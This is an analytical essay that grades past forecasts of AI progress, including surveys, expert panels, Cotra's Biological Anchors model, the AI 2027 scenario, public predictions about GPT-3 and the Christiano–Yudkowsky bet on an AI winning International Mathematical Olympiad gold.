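AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 asking what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The respondents came mostly through the organisers' posts on X and a newsletter, and competed for places on a leaderboard.

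The forecasters were unrepresentative of both the public and AI researchers. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI Impacts survey from the same winter put even odds at 2042. About three-quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

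| Question | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 matches a human reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
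| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a much better record than Hypermind's. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast, however, resulted from two errors that cancelled out. During the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. OpenAI had measured the 25% itself, and o3 scored only 18.7% on Epoch AI's own tests, which decided the final result.

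Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench, partly because of how they expected companies to behave. Many reasonably thought the labs would work hard to raise their SWE-bench scores, which the labs like to advertise, but scores still stalled near 80%. They also thought the labs would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny, but this was a poor guide to the Cybench results.

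The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024 and was too low by the end of that year. Correcting it to about $6.4 billion and tripling it, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The respondents were more bullish about AI than almost anyone else, yet they underestimated its revenue. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

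Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within the range expected by chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor guide to when machines will replace workers, so forecasting benchmarks well for a year doesn't settle who is right about the longer term.

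### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, a new set of questions about AI each month for three years. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers among the experts. LEAP also repeats questions to the same people, so the institute can track changes of mind, which the AI Impacts surveys can't do. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth round, the first to repeat questions.

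The panel's median forecasts don't reflect the experts' considerable doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to uncertainty within each person's answer and about half to disagreement between people. The vast majority of forecasts also fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its early results. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress, but reported their answers as probabilities of fast or slow progress. A blogger known as titotal noticed the error, and *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction. The answers weren't such probabilities, because someone might be 90% sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a third of the other panellists to call it rapid.

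Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 scorecard draws on its forecasts as well as his own. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more bullish than most of the panel's, but AI had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above each group's average. AI reached 53% a year before that deadline.

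AI Digest's respondents did much better on FrontierMath than LEAP's panellists, despite having less information. In the winter before LEAP began, they forecast 40% for the end of 2025, while most panellists later expected less than that even for the end of 2026. The respondents had chosen to answer a newsletter's survey about AI progress, so they had probably been following the benchmarks closely, or had expected rapid progress all along and happened to be right. General knowledge of AI can't explain the difference, because the panel has more eminent members.

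Todd's other comparisons mostly point the same way:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
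| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

He ranks superforecasters and the public as the furthest behind, with AI experts somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected within six months took between six and 18. "Slightly" understates the error at the top of that range, where things took three times as long as expected. A forecaster who predicted 18 months for something that took six would look much too pessimistic.

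Scoring in October biases the count toward forecasts that were too low, as scoring the 2016 survey early does, because most of Todd's examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 and can't yet have proved too high. He thinks his own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion across the leading companies, may prove too high. The forecasts that AI has already beaten will still be too low at the end of the year, such as the forecast of 32% on a test where AI has scored 94%.

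Ajeya Cotra, who writes for Planned Obsolescence, came third among the 421 respondents to the survey about 2025, but one of her forecasts for 2026 was evidently far off. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that she made new predictions in mid-January 2026, and that by early March her forecast for METR's time horizon at 50% success was clearly too conservative.

### A scenario that ran too fast

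*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent in 2027. Many readers thought its timeline was far too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its figures for 2025 by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario allows 12 months for a change that in fact takes 18, progress is at 67% of the scenario's pace.

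They put the overall pace at about 65% and, with more data in July 2026, at about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90% in its mid-2026 review. The estimate depends almost as much on the method as on the data. The 65% comes from first grouping related predictions, such as those about revenue or computing power. Counting each prediction separately instead gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

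Progress on SWE-bench Verified was the clearest shortfall. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. According to Todd, revenue was well ahead of the scenario by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the leading company.

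Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace of the curve the authors published, which would make their forecast look far too bullish. But their graph contained a mistake. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a curve their model actually implied, so the forecast would look right if graded on the model.

The scenario described roughly the most likely single course of events, which isn't quite a forecast either. Its authors' median dates were later, because delays could last years while there was a limit to how much sooner things could happen. They also had a decent record in an ordinary contest. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors, at 16th out of 413 in the survey about 2025, and Kokotajlo at 41st. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

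### How many separate mistakes?

The questions in these contests overlap, so counting every underestimate separately would overstate the evidence that people have a general bias against expecting progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI outcomes. If these had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000, and forecasters whose beliefs implied that would have been badly wrong. If one cause decided all four, so that the Olympiad medal could come only if the other scores were also high, the chance would have been 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The truth is somewhere between the two cases, and probably nearer the second, since better general-purpose language models raise scores on all of these tests.

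The tournament also recorded some of the beliefs behind the scores. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, and experts by about 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Superforecasters also expected better methods to make training 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5.

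A forecaster who expects 10% more spending and a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency every year will expect the equivalent of 2.4 times as much computing power after two years. One who expects 60% and 2.7-fold will expect about 19 times as much. The first forecaster will probably predict scores that are too low on MATH, MMLU and any other test where scores improve with computing power. A judge would count these as several errors, even though they all came from one or two wrong assumptions about spending and efficiency.

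Different contests also share benchmarks and people. MATH and MMLU appear in both the 2021 and 2022 contests, and FrontierMath appears in both the survey for 2025 and LEAP. Lifland forecast in Steinhardt's contest, helped to run the survey about 2025, co-wrote *AI 2027* and then helped to grade it. Todd attributes his own early misses largely to one judgement, about whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last.

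The forecasters' errors varied too much to be corrected by adding a few points to every forecast. They were large in 2022, small for Steinhardt and Metaculus in 2023, small for most of AI Digest's benchmark questions in 2025, and large again in 2026, when Todd's panel underestimated progress. The crowd overestimated progress on MATH in the year after Minerva, and AI Digest's respondents did the same on FrontierMath just after o3. Forecasters may be slow to expect a jump and then too quick to expect another, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

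The tally also depends on which questions are asked and whose predictions are scored. Forecasters slightly underestimated progress on one of the 2021 vision tests and slightly overestimated it on the other. If Steinhardt had chosen four vision tests, his contest might now be an example of good forecasting. Choosing different people can reverse the result. *2025 in AI predictions* collects striking public statements and grades 12 that concerned 2025. Nine overestimated AI progress and only one clearly underestimated it. One person, for example, predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, when the best score was 37.2%. The article warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Superforecasters are chosen for their record on other subjects, which avoids that problem but means they know less about AI.

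These contests are evidence that some forecasters underestimated AI progress in some years, but not of a general bias. Experienced forecasters without much knowledge of AI greatly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, and underestimated them again after 2024. People who followed the field closely did better in some years, and those who expected the fastest progress sometimes expected too much.

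A forecaster can also be overconfident in either direction, and this can be detected before anyone knows the results. In November 2024 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One reason he gave, in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), was that many people held very confident opinions about AI's future and would have been equally confident five years earlier. He asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest.

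Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half of the ranges people gave for that question can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct response by answering "between 0% and 100%", yet people chose narrow ranges that contradicted one another. Even careful forecasters could have the bad luck to all miss the same surprise on a single question, but Carlini found the same pattern in all 30. It appeared both among readers who thought AI would soon take everyone's job and among those who thought language models would never do anything useful.

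AI Digest's respondents did better at this. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87% of their 80% ranges contained the result, so the ranges were if anything too wide. The figure was 77% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. But giving a range was optional, and well under half of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who did may have thought hardest about how wrong they could be.

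## A 2020 forecast built from computing power, and what it got wrong

Survey answers and contest entries seldom come with their reasoning, so when one proves wrong it is hard to tell which belief was at fault. It is easier to tell with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train a "transformative" AI system. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, which is a different target from the surveys' HLMI.

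Her central date was around 2050, so nobody can say yet whether the conclusion is wrong. But we can check several of the numbers behind it, because they cover the years since 2020.

### From brains to a date

Cotra measured computing power in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so she used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors".

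The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years, only three times as much as GPT-3's training. The highest is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, roughly 10^41 FLOP. Another is based on the amount of information in the human genome. The remaining three are estimates of how much training an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain would need.

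For these three, the estimate depends heavily on how long the network must work on each training example before it gets feedback, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. Suppose a network uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and needs 22 trillion examples, about the median in her report. If each example takes one second, as it roughly does for a language model, training takes about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If each example takes 1,000 seconds, training takes 1,000 times as much compute. Cotra's short-horizon anchor covers that range, and the medium and long anchors cover longer horizons. Epoch AI notes that she spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and left 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low.

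She then projected how much "effective computation" developers could buy, meaning the number of FLOP multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the FLOP, each FLOP counts as three. Hadshar sets out the main assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and the table also shows them as growth per year.

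| Input | Cotra's assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Prices halve every 2.5 years | 1.3-fold |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling about every two years | 1.4-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | The FLOP needed for a given result halve every 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold |

Cotra based the spending figure on what a large technology company could afford. She thought that by 2040 a project to build transformative AI could spend hundreds of billions of dollars, about $100 billion of it on the final training run. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, by analogy with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

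The amount of computation people can afford rises each year, while the amount required stays the same (or falls, if better algorithms are counted as reducing it), so the affordable amount eventually reaches the required amount. The requirement is expressed as a probability distribution, so the date is too. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives the result as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out that the inputs were very open to debate: for 2036, Cotra's conservative settings gave 2%, her best guess 18% and her aggressive settings 45%.

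### Why growth rates matter so much

Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses Epoch AI's estimates that the computation available for training actually grew 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year.

A simplified example shows how such differences change the date. Suppose that at the start of 2025 the largest affordable training run falls short of the requirement by a factor of a billion (10^9). If effective computation grows g-fold a year, closing the gap takes 9 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. Multiplying Cotra's rates, with 1.3 for algorithms, gives a g of about 2.43.

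| Assumption | Growth per year | The gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.43-fold | 2048 |
| Her rates, but algorithms improve 3.0-fold | 5.6-fold | 2037 |
| Her rates, but physical computation grows 3.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Both changes | 10.8-fold | 2033 |

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. If the system needed 1,000 times as much computation, it would arrive almost eight years later at Cotra's rates but less than three years later at the measured rates.

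But the measured rates probably can't last until 2033. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would pass $300 billion, about 1% of American GDP, in 2031. After that, the growth would have to come from cheaper chips, better algorithms or a willingness to spend more than Cotra thought anyone would.

### The inputs against the record

Alexander took the measured figures from John Crox's report card on a later model that Tom Davidson published through Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson kept Cotra's basic framework and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the research that improves AI. He estimated that a system able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective computation as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He then simulated how long that increase would take. According to Alexander, this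 brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with projections from companies' plans. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, did not account for training runs getting longer, and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

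This verdict is fair for the years up to 2025. Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020, and she expected a $1 billion run in 2025, which implies that spending would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 a year. Combined with her assumption about prices, this means physical computation would have grown about threefold a year, close to the measured 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for at least four-fifths of the shortfall in effective computation.

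Cotra's assumption about spending matters more after 2025, when the model has spending growth slowing to 1.4-fold a year just as companies were starting to spend far more. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show what the largest training run cost. But if training budgets have grown even half as fast, the assumption about spending will soon have added as much to the forecast's error as the one about algorithms.

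Her forecast of chip prices held up better, apart from its starting point. In 2022 she calculated that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as many FLOP in 2020 as she had assumed, because a better chip was available, big companies got discounts, and developers used more of their chips' capacity. In the simplified example, a tenfold correction changes the forecast by less than three years.

### A small study of image classifiers

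Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

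That is already a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as classifying images, but couldn't do so for a transformative system that didn't exist. They might also have to solve several problems separately, such as vision, language and motor control. These arguments were reasonable, but the adjustment took her estimate further from the measured rate. In the simplified example, the study's rate would have closed the gap in 2043 instead of 2048, and the measured rate closes it in 2037. Her adjustment and the study's rate therefore each account for about half of the error.

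Alexander thinks the study was misleading because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the big savings. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much more conservative than Cotra about spending and chip prices, but less so about algorithmic progress. Hadshar reports that they expected the computation needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years.

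The figure of 3.0 isn't very firm either, because it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated a halving every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, which is still far above 1.3.

The forecast's broad premises held up better than its numbers. Cotra assumed an 80% chance that the machine learning methods of 2020, scaled up with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, could produce a transformative system. Since then AI has improved largely through building huge data centers, and scaling has continued to produce gains, though many people expected it to stop. Alexander adds that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is much weaker support because nobody has a way to measure the remaining distance.

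### Cotra's move to 2040

Well before the retrospectives, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The first reason she gave was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including most scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also no longer thought that the first such system would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. This allowed shorter training horizons, which can cut the computing power required by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Her other reasons included the corrected chip prices, surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks, and the prospect that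 more investment and help from AI would speed up research.

A higher measured rate of algorithmic progress was not among the main reasons for the ten-year revision, although a reader of the *Two-year update* asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years when newer data suggested every year. Most of the revision therefore came from rethinking what a transformative system would need, and the largest known error in the growth rates stayed roughly the same.

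Another reader objected that her new probabilities rose by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that at some point in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing the amount. Anthropic's total spending on computing reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in 2026.

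### Too early, too late or the wrong method

Some critics thought Cotra's date was too early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued in February 2022 that chip prices would not keep halving every 2.5 years for half a century, and that using single figures for uncertain growth rates had made her range of dates too narrow. Adjusting the model for both points made the forecast later and less certain.

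The superforecasters' estimates support the same conclusion. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model and got a date of around 2090. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to grow only slowly after that. Many had multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra had started from what companies could afford. By 2023 a training run had already cost more than $35 million. The superforecasters themselves expected transformative AI even later than 2090. They separately gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gave 35%.

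These objections have held up poorly in the short run. The one about chip prices over 50 years could still prove right, but it will hardly matter if growth in the 2020s and 2030s is fast enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, criticized the forecast on the grounds that if you don't understand how intelligence works, your guesses about how much computation it needs have no connection to the real answer, and averaging them doesn't help. A new method can also change how much computation a system needs. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but thought the report could still set rough limits on when transformative AI was likely. That is a more modest use of the report than quoting its median, as most people did.

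Alexander's retrospective revived the dispute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replied that the method itself was at fault, not only one bad input. Rough estimates work when each guess is within a factor of about two, because some errors cancel out, so the product of five such guesses is typically off by a factor of less than five. They don't work when one of the guesses has no known relation to the answer. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation, though the thoughts of individual worms had little to do with how people evolved.

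Alexander argues in the forecast's defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. That eases the concern about the worms, but the forecast still depends on the brain-sized network and the length of its training horizon, where Cotra's own uncertainty covered several factors of a thousand. *Open Thread 422* reports a related objection from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing other machines with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular.

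The reply also argues that AI progress has sped up because models now do more computation while answering a question, which Cotra's model left out. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that the extra computation during answering added about two years of progress almost for free, but that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Part of the dispute is whether to count the extra reasoning as a better algorithm, which would mean Cotra's model was usable but had one wrong number, or as a new way to use computing power, which would mean the model was incomplete.

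### The untested half

The comparisons with data so far test how fast effective computation grows, but not how much of it a transformative system needs, which Cotra considered the most uncertain part. The forecast date is about as sensitive to that requirement as to the growth rate. With growth rates close to Epoch AI's, Davidson's model puts the automation of the whole economy in late 2034 instead of 2040. If growth is left unchanged and the requirement is cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the model puts it in 2032. The lower requirement is based on a rough guess that the systems of 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks.

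*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, much earlier than Cotra's, and calls for independent groups to compare their predictions with results. Cotra's original date could still turn out right if she underestimated the requirement as well as the growth. In the simplified example, if the measured growth continued, the requirement would have to be about 10^15 times greater to give 2048 again. If growth in spending or progress in algorithms slowed sharply, a much smaller increase would be enough.

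## Public predictions and bets about language models

Cotra gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 could, with enough scaling, produce a transformative system. Many researchers at the time thought scaling was close to a dead end. Researchers argued about this in public, usually over GPT-3, and some staked money or reputation on the answer. These statements come from a handful of people, so we can't infer from them what the field believed, but they record why each person expected what they did, which a survey median leaves out.

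### Two readings of GPT-3

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology and statistics, published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after the GPT-3 paper came out. His argument starts from GPT-3's training task, predicting the next word. Spelling, grammar and common facts improve almost every prediction, so a model learns those first. Reasoning helps only occasionally. In most sentences about a chess game, knowing stock phrases is enough to guess the next word, but guessing the move that comes after "and White won with" takes some understanding of the position. Once a model has learned the common patterns, it can improve only by getting the rare, hard cases right.

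GPT-3's errors were still falling smoothly as the model grew, and it could pick up a task from a few examples even though nobody had designed it to. Branwen inferred that larger models trained on more data would keep gaining abilities in the same way.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published in August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. They put all 157 prompts online and judged a little under half of the answers to be failures.

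In one prompt, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it and die. In another prompt, a defence lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his expensive bathing suit is clean, and GPT-3 wrote that he wears the bathing suit to court. When asked how to get a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow, GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

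Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but almost nothing about the world they describe. They knew that rewording could help, since GPT-3 correctly called the drink safe when they set the juice problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. But they objected that nobody could tell in advance which wording would work. Branwen answered this kind of test with the slogan "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", which he repeated in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his May 2022 retrospective.

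Both points are sound, because Marcus and Davis were asking whether GPT-3 was reliable and Branwen was asking what it was capable of. But Branwen's slogan risks making it impossible for any test to count against the model, because every wrong answer can be blamed on the prompt. His position was still testable because he also predicted that larger successors would stop failing.

Chatbots from GPT-4 onwards answer that the juice is harmless, advise the lawyer not to wear the bathing suit, and suggest tilting the table or taking its legs off. Success on these exact prompts proves little, since they have been on the web since 2020 and later models may have trained on them. But the same models also handle new questions of the same kind.

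It's less clear that scale alone produced the improvement. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a story about someone who can't smell their drink sounds like the start of a poisoning. OpenAI later fine-tuned its models to treat a prompt as a request for help, which probably removed some of the sillier answers without adding any knowledge. Much of the progress in mathematics since 2024 has come from training models to reason at length before answering. Branwen was right that models would keep gaining abilities, and roughly right that scale would be the reason.

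Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The title has proved a poor forecast of where progress would stop, but his narrower complaint that language models state falsehoods fluently and unpredictably has held up much better.

Branwen has gone back and marked his later forecasts, which makes them a useful check on his judgement. In 2022 he expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later and the others rushed to follow. He calls this his most important wrong prediction, and says in his defence that nobody at OpenAI foresaw it either. He also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by slightly altered pictures, which he marks as still unproven. He did better on video generation, which he expected AI to master next, and he wondered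 whether automated theorem proving was about to improve suddenly.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, the month that Steinhardt's contest opened, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the forum LessWrong. It tells the story of AI year by year, with each year meant as a plausible continuation of the one before. This was nearly four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. Here are some of its main claims:

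| Year in the essay | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies fine-tune models into chatbots, which people enjoy and intellectuals find shallow | Right (ChatGPT, November 2022) |
| 2022 | The leading labs' main models handle images as well as text | About a year late (GPT-4, 2023) |
| 2023 | Training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, amid enormous hype | Roughly right; Sam Altman put GPT-4 at more than $100 million |
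| 2024 | The largest training run is still about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Right, on Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Wrong; ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in the year to December 2024 |
| 2024 | America and China fight over chips, with export controls | Two years sooner (October 2022) |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Up to three years sooner (Meta's Cicero, November 2022) |
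| 2025 | Researchers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Right, or slightly sooner (OpenAI's o1, September 2024) |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious economic work, but world growth hasn't sped up | Right so far |
| 2026 | Propaganda and censorship by AI have helped to split the internet into separate ideological territories | Mostly wrong |

This is remarkable for something written 15 months before ChatGPT. At the time, Hypermind's forecasters were predicting a score of 12.7% on MATH for the following summer.

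When Kokotajlo was wrong about the technology, he usually expected progress to be too slow. He predicted that models in 2024 would write notes to themselves as they worked but drift into gibberish, whereas a similar method made o1 much better at mathematics and programming that year. He wrote little about either subject in the essay, though both were among the areas where AI improved fastest. His predictions about society were worse than those about technology. He expected hype to fade in 2024, a reasonable guess given the history of self-driving cars, and to return in 2026, but companies' spending on AI never paused.

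Some of these verdicts are generous. Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league, which is very good but may not be what "expert" suggests. The ten claims were also selected from a long essay, and another reader could choose ten that came out worse. A larger problem is that Kokotajlo gave no probabilities. Someone who thought each year's events were 60% likely could have written the same story as someone who thought they were 10% likely, but the two would deserve different amounts of credit.

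### The Olympiad wager

Paul Christiano, who had led research on AI alignment at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky did give probabilities. They had argued in late 2021 about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with weaker systems having large economic effects before stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected jumps that couldn't be predicted from trend lines. They struggled to find near-term events about which they would make different predictions, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for high-school students, was one of the few candidates.

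In February 2022, Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The experts in the 2022 tournament, at 8.6%, were close to Christiano. The two men staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by having given twice as much probability to what happened.

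| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Who gains, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky, 1 bit |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | Christiano, 0.13 bits |

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that in 2024, AI systems combining generative methods with formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof, reached silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's entry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but it took up to three days on some problems, while students get four and a half hours for each set of three.

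In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives its score as 35, which was exactly the threshold for gold that year, and adds that former medallists, not the IMO, marked the proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification, so the wager doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's markers. Several more systems claimed gold scores, about half of them using formal verification, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025).

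Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit of credit, which means that if you had thought the two men equally likely to be the better guide, you should now favour him by two to one. That is a real but small change, about as much as you would learn from a single question in a forecasting contest. Neither man had expected a gold medal, since even Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%.

Christiano made a second prediction, which held up. He gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of those contests. To prevent arguments, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects. This definition decided the outcome in 2024, when Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five students had solved. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and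 the system failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and both gold-medal systems missed it.

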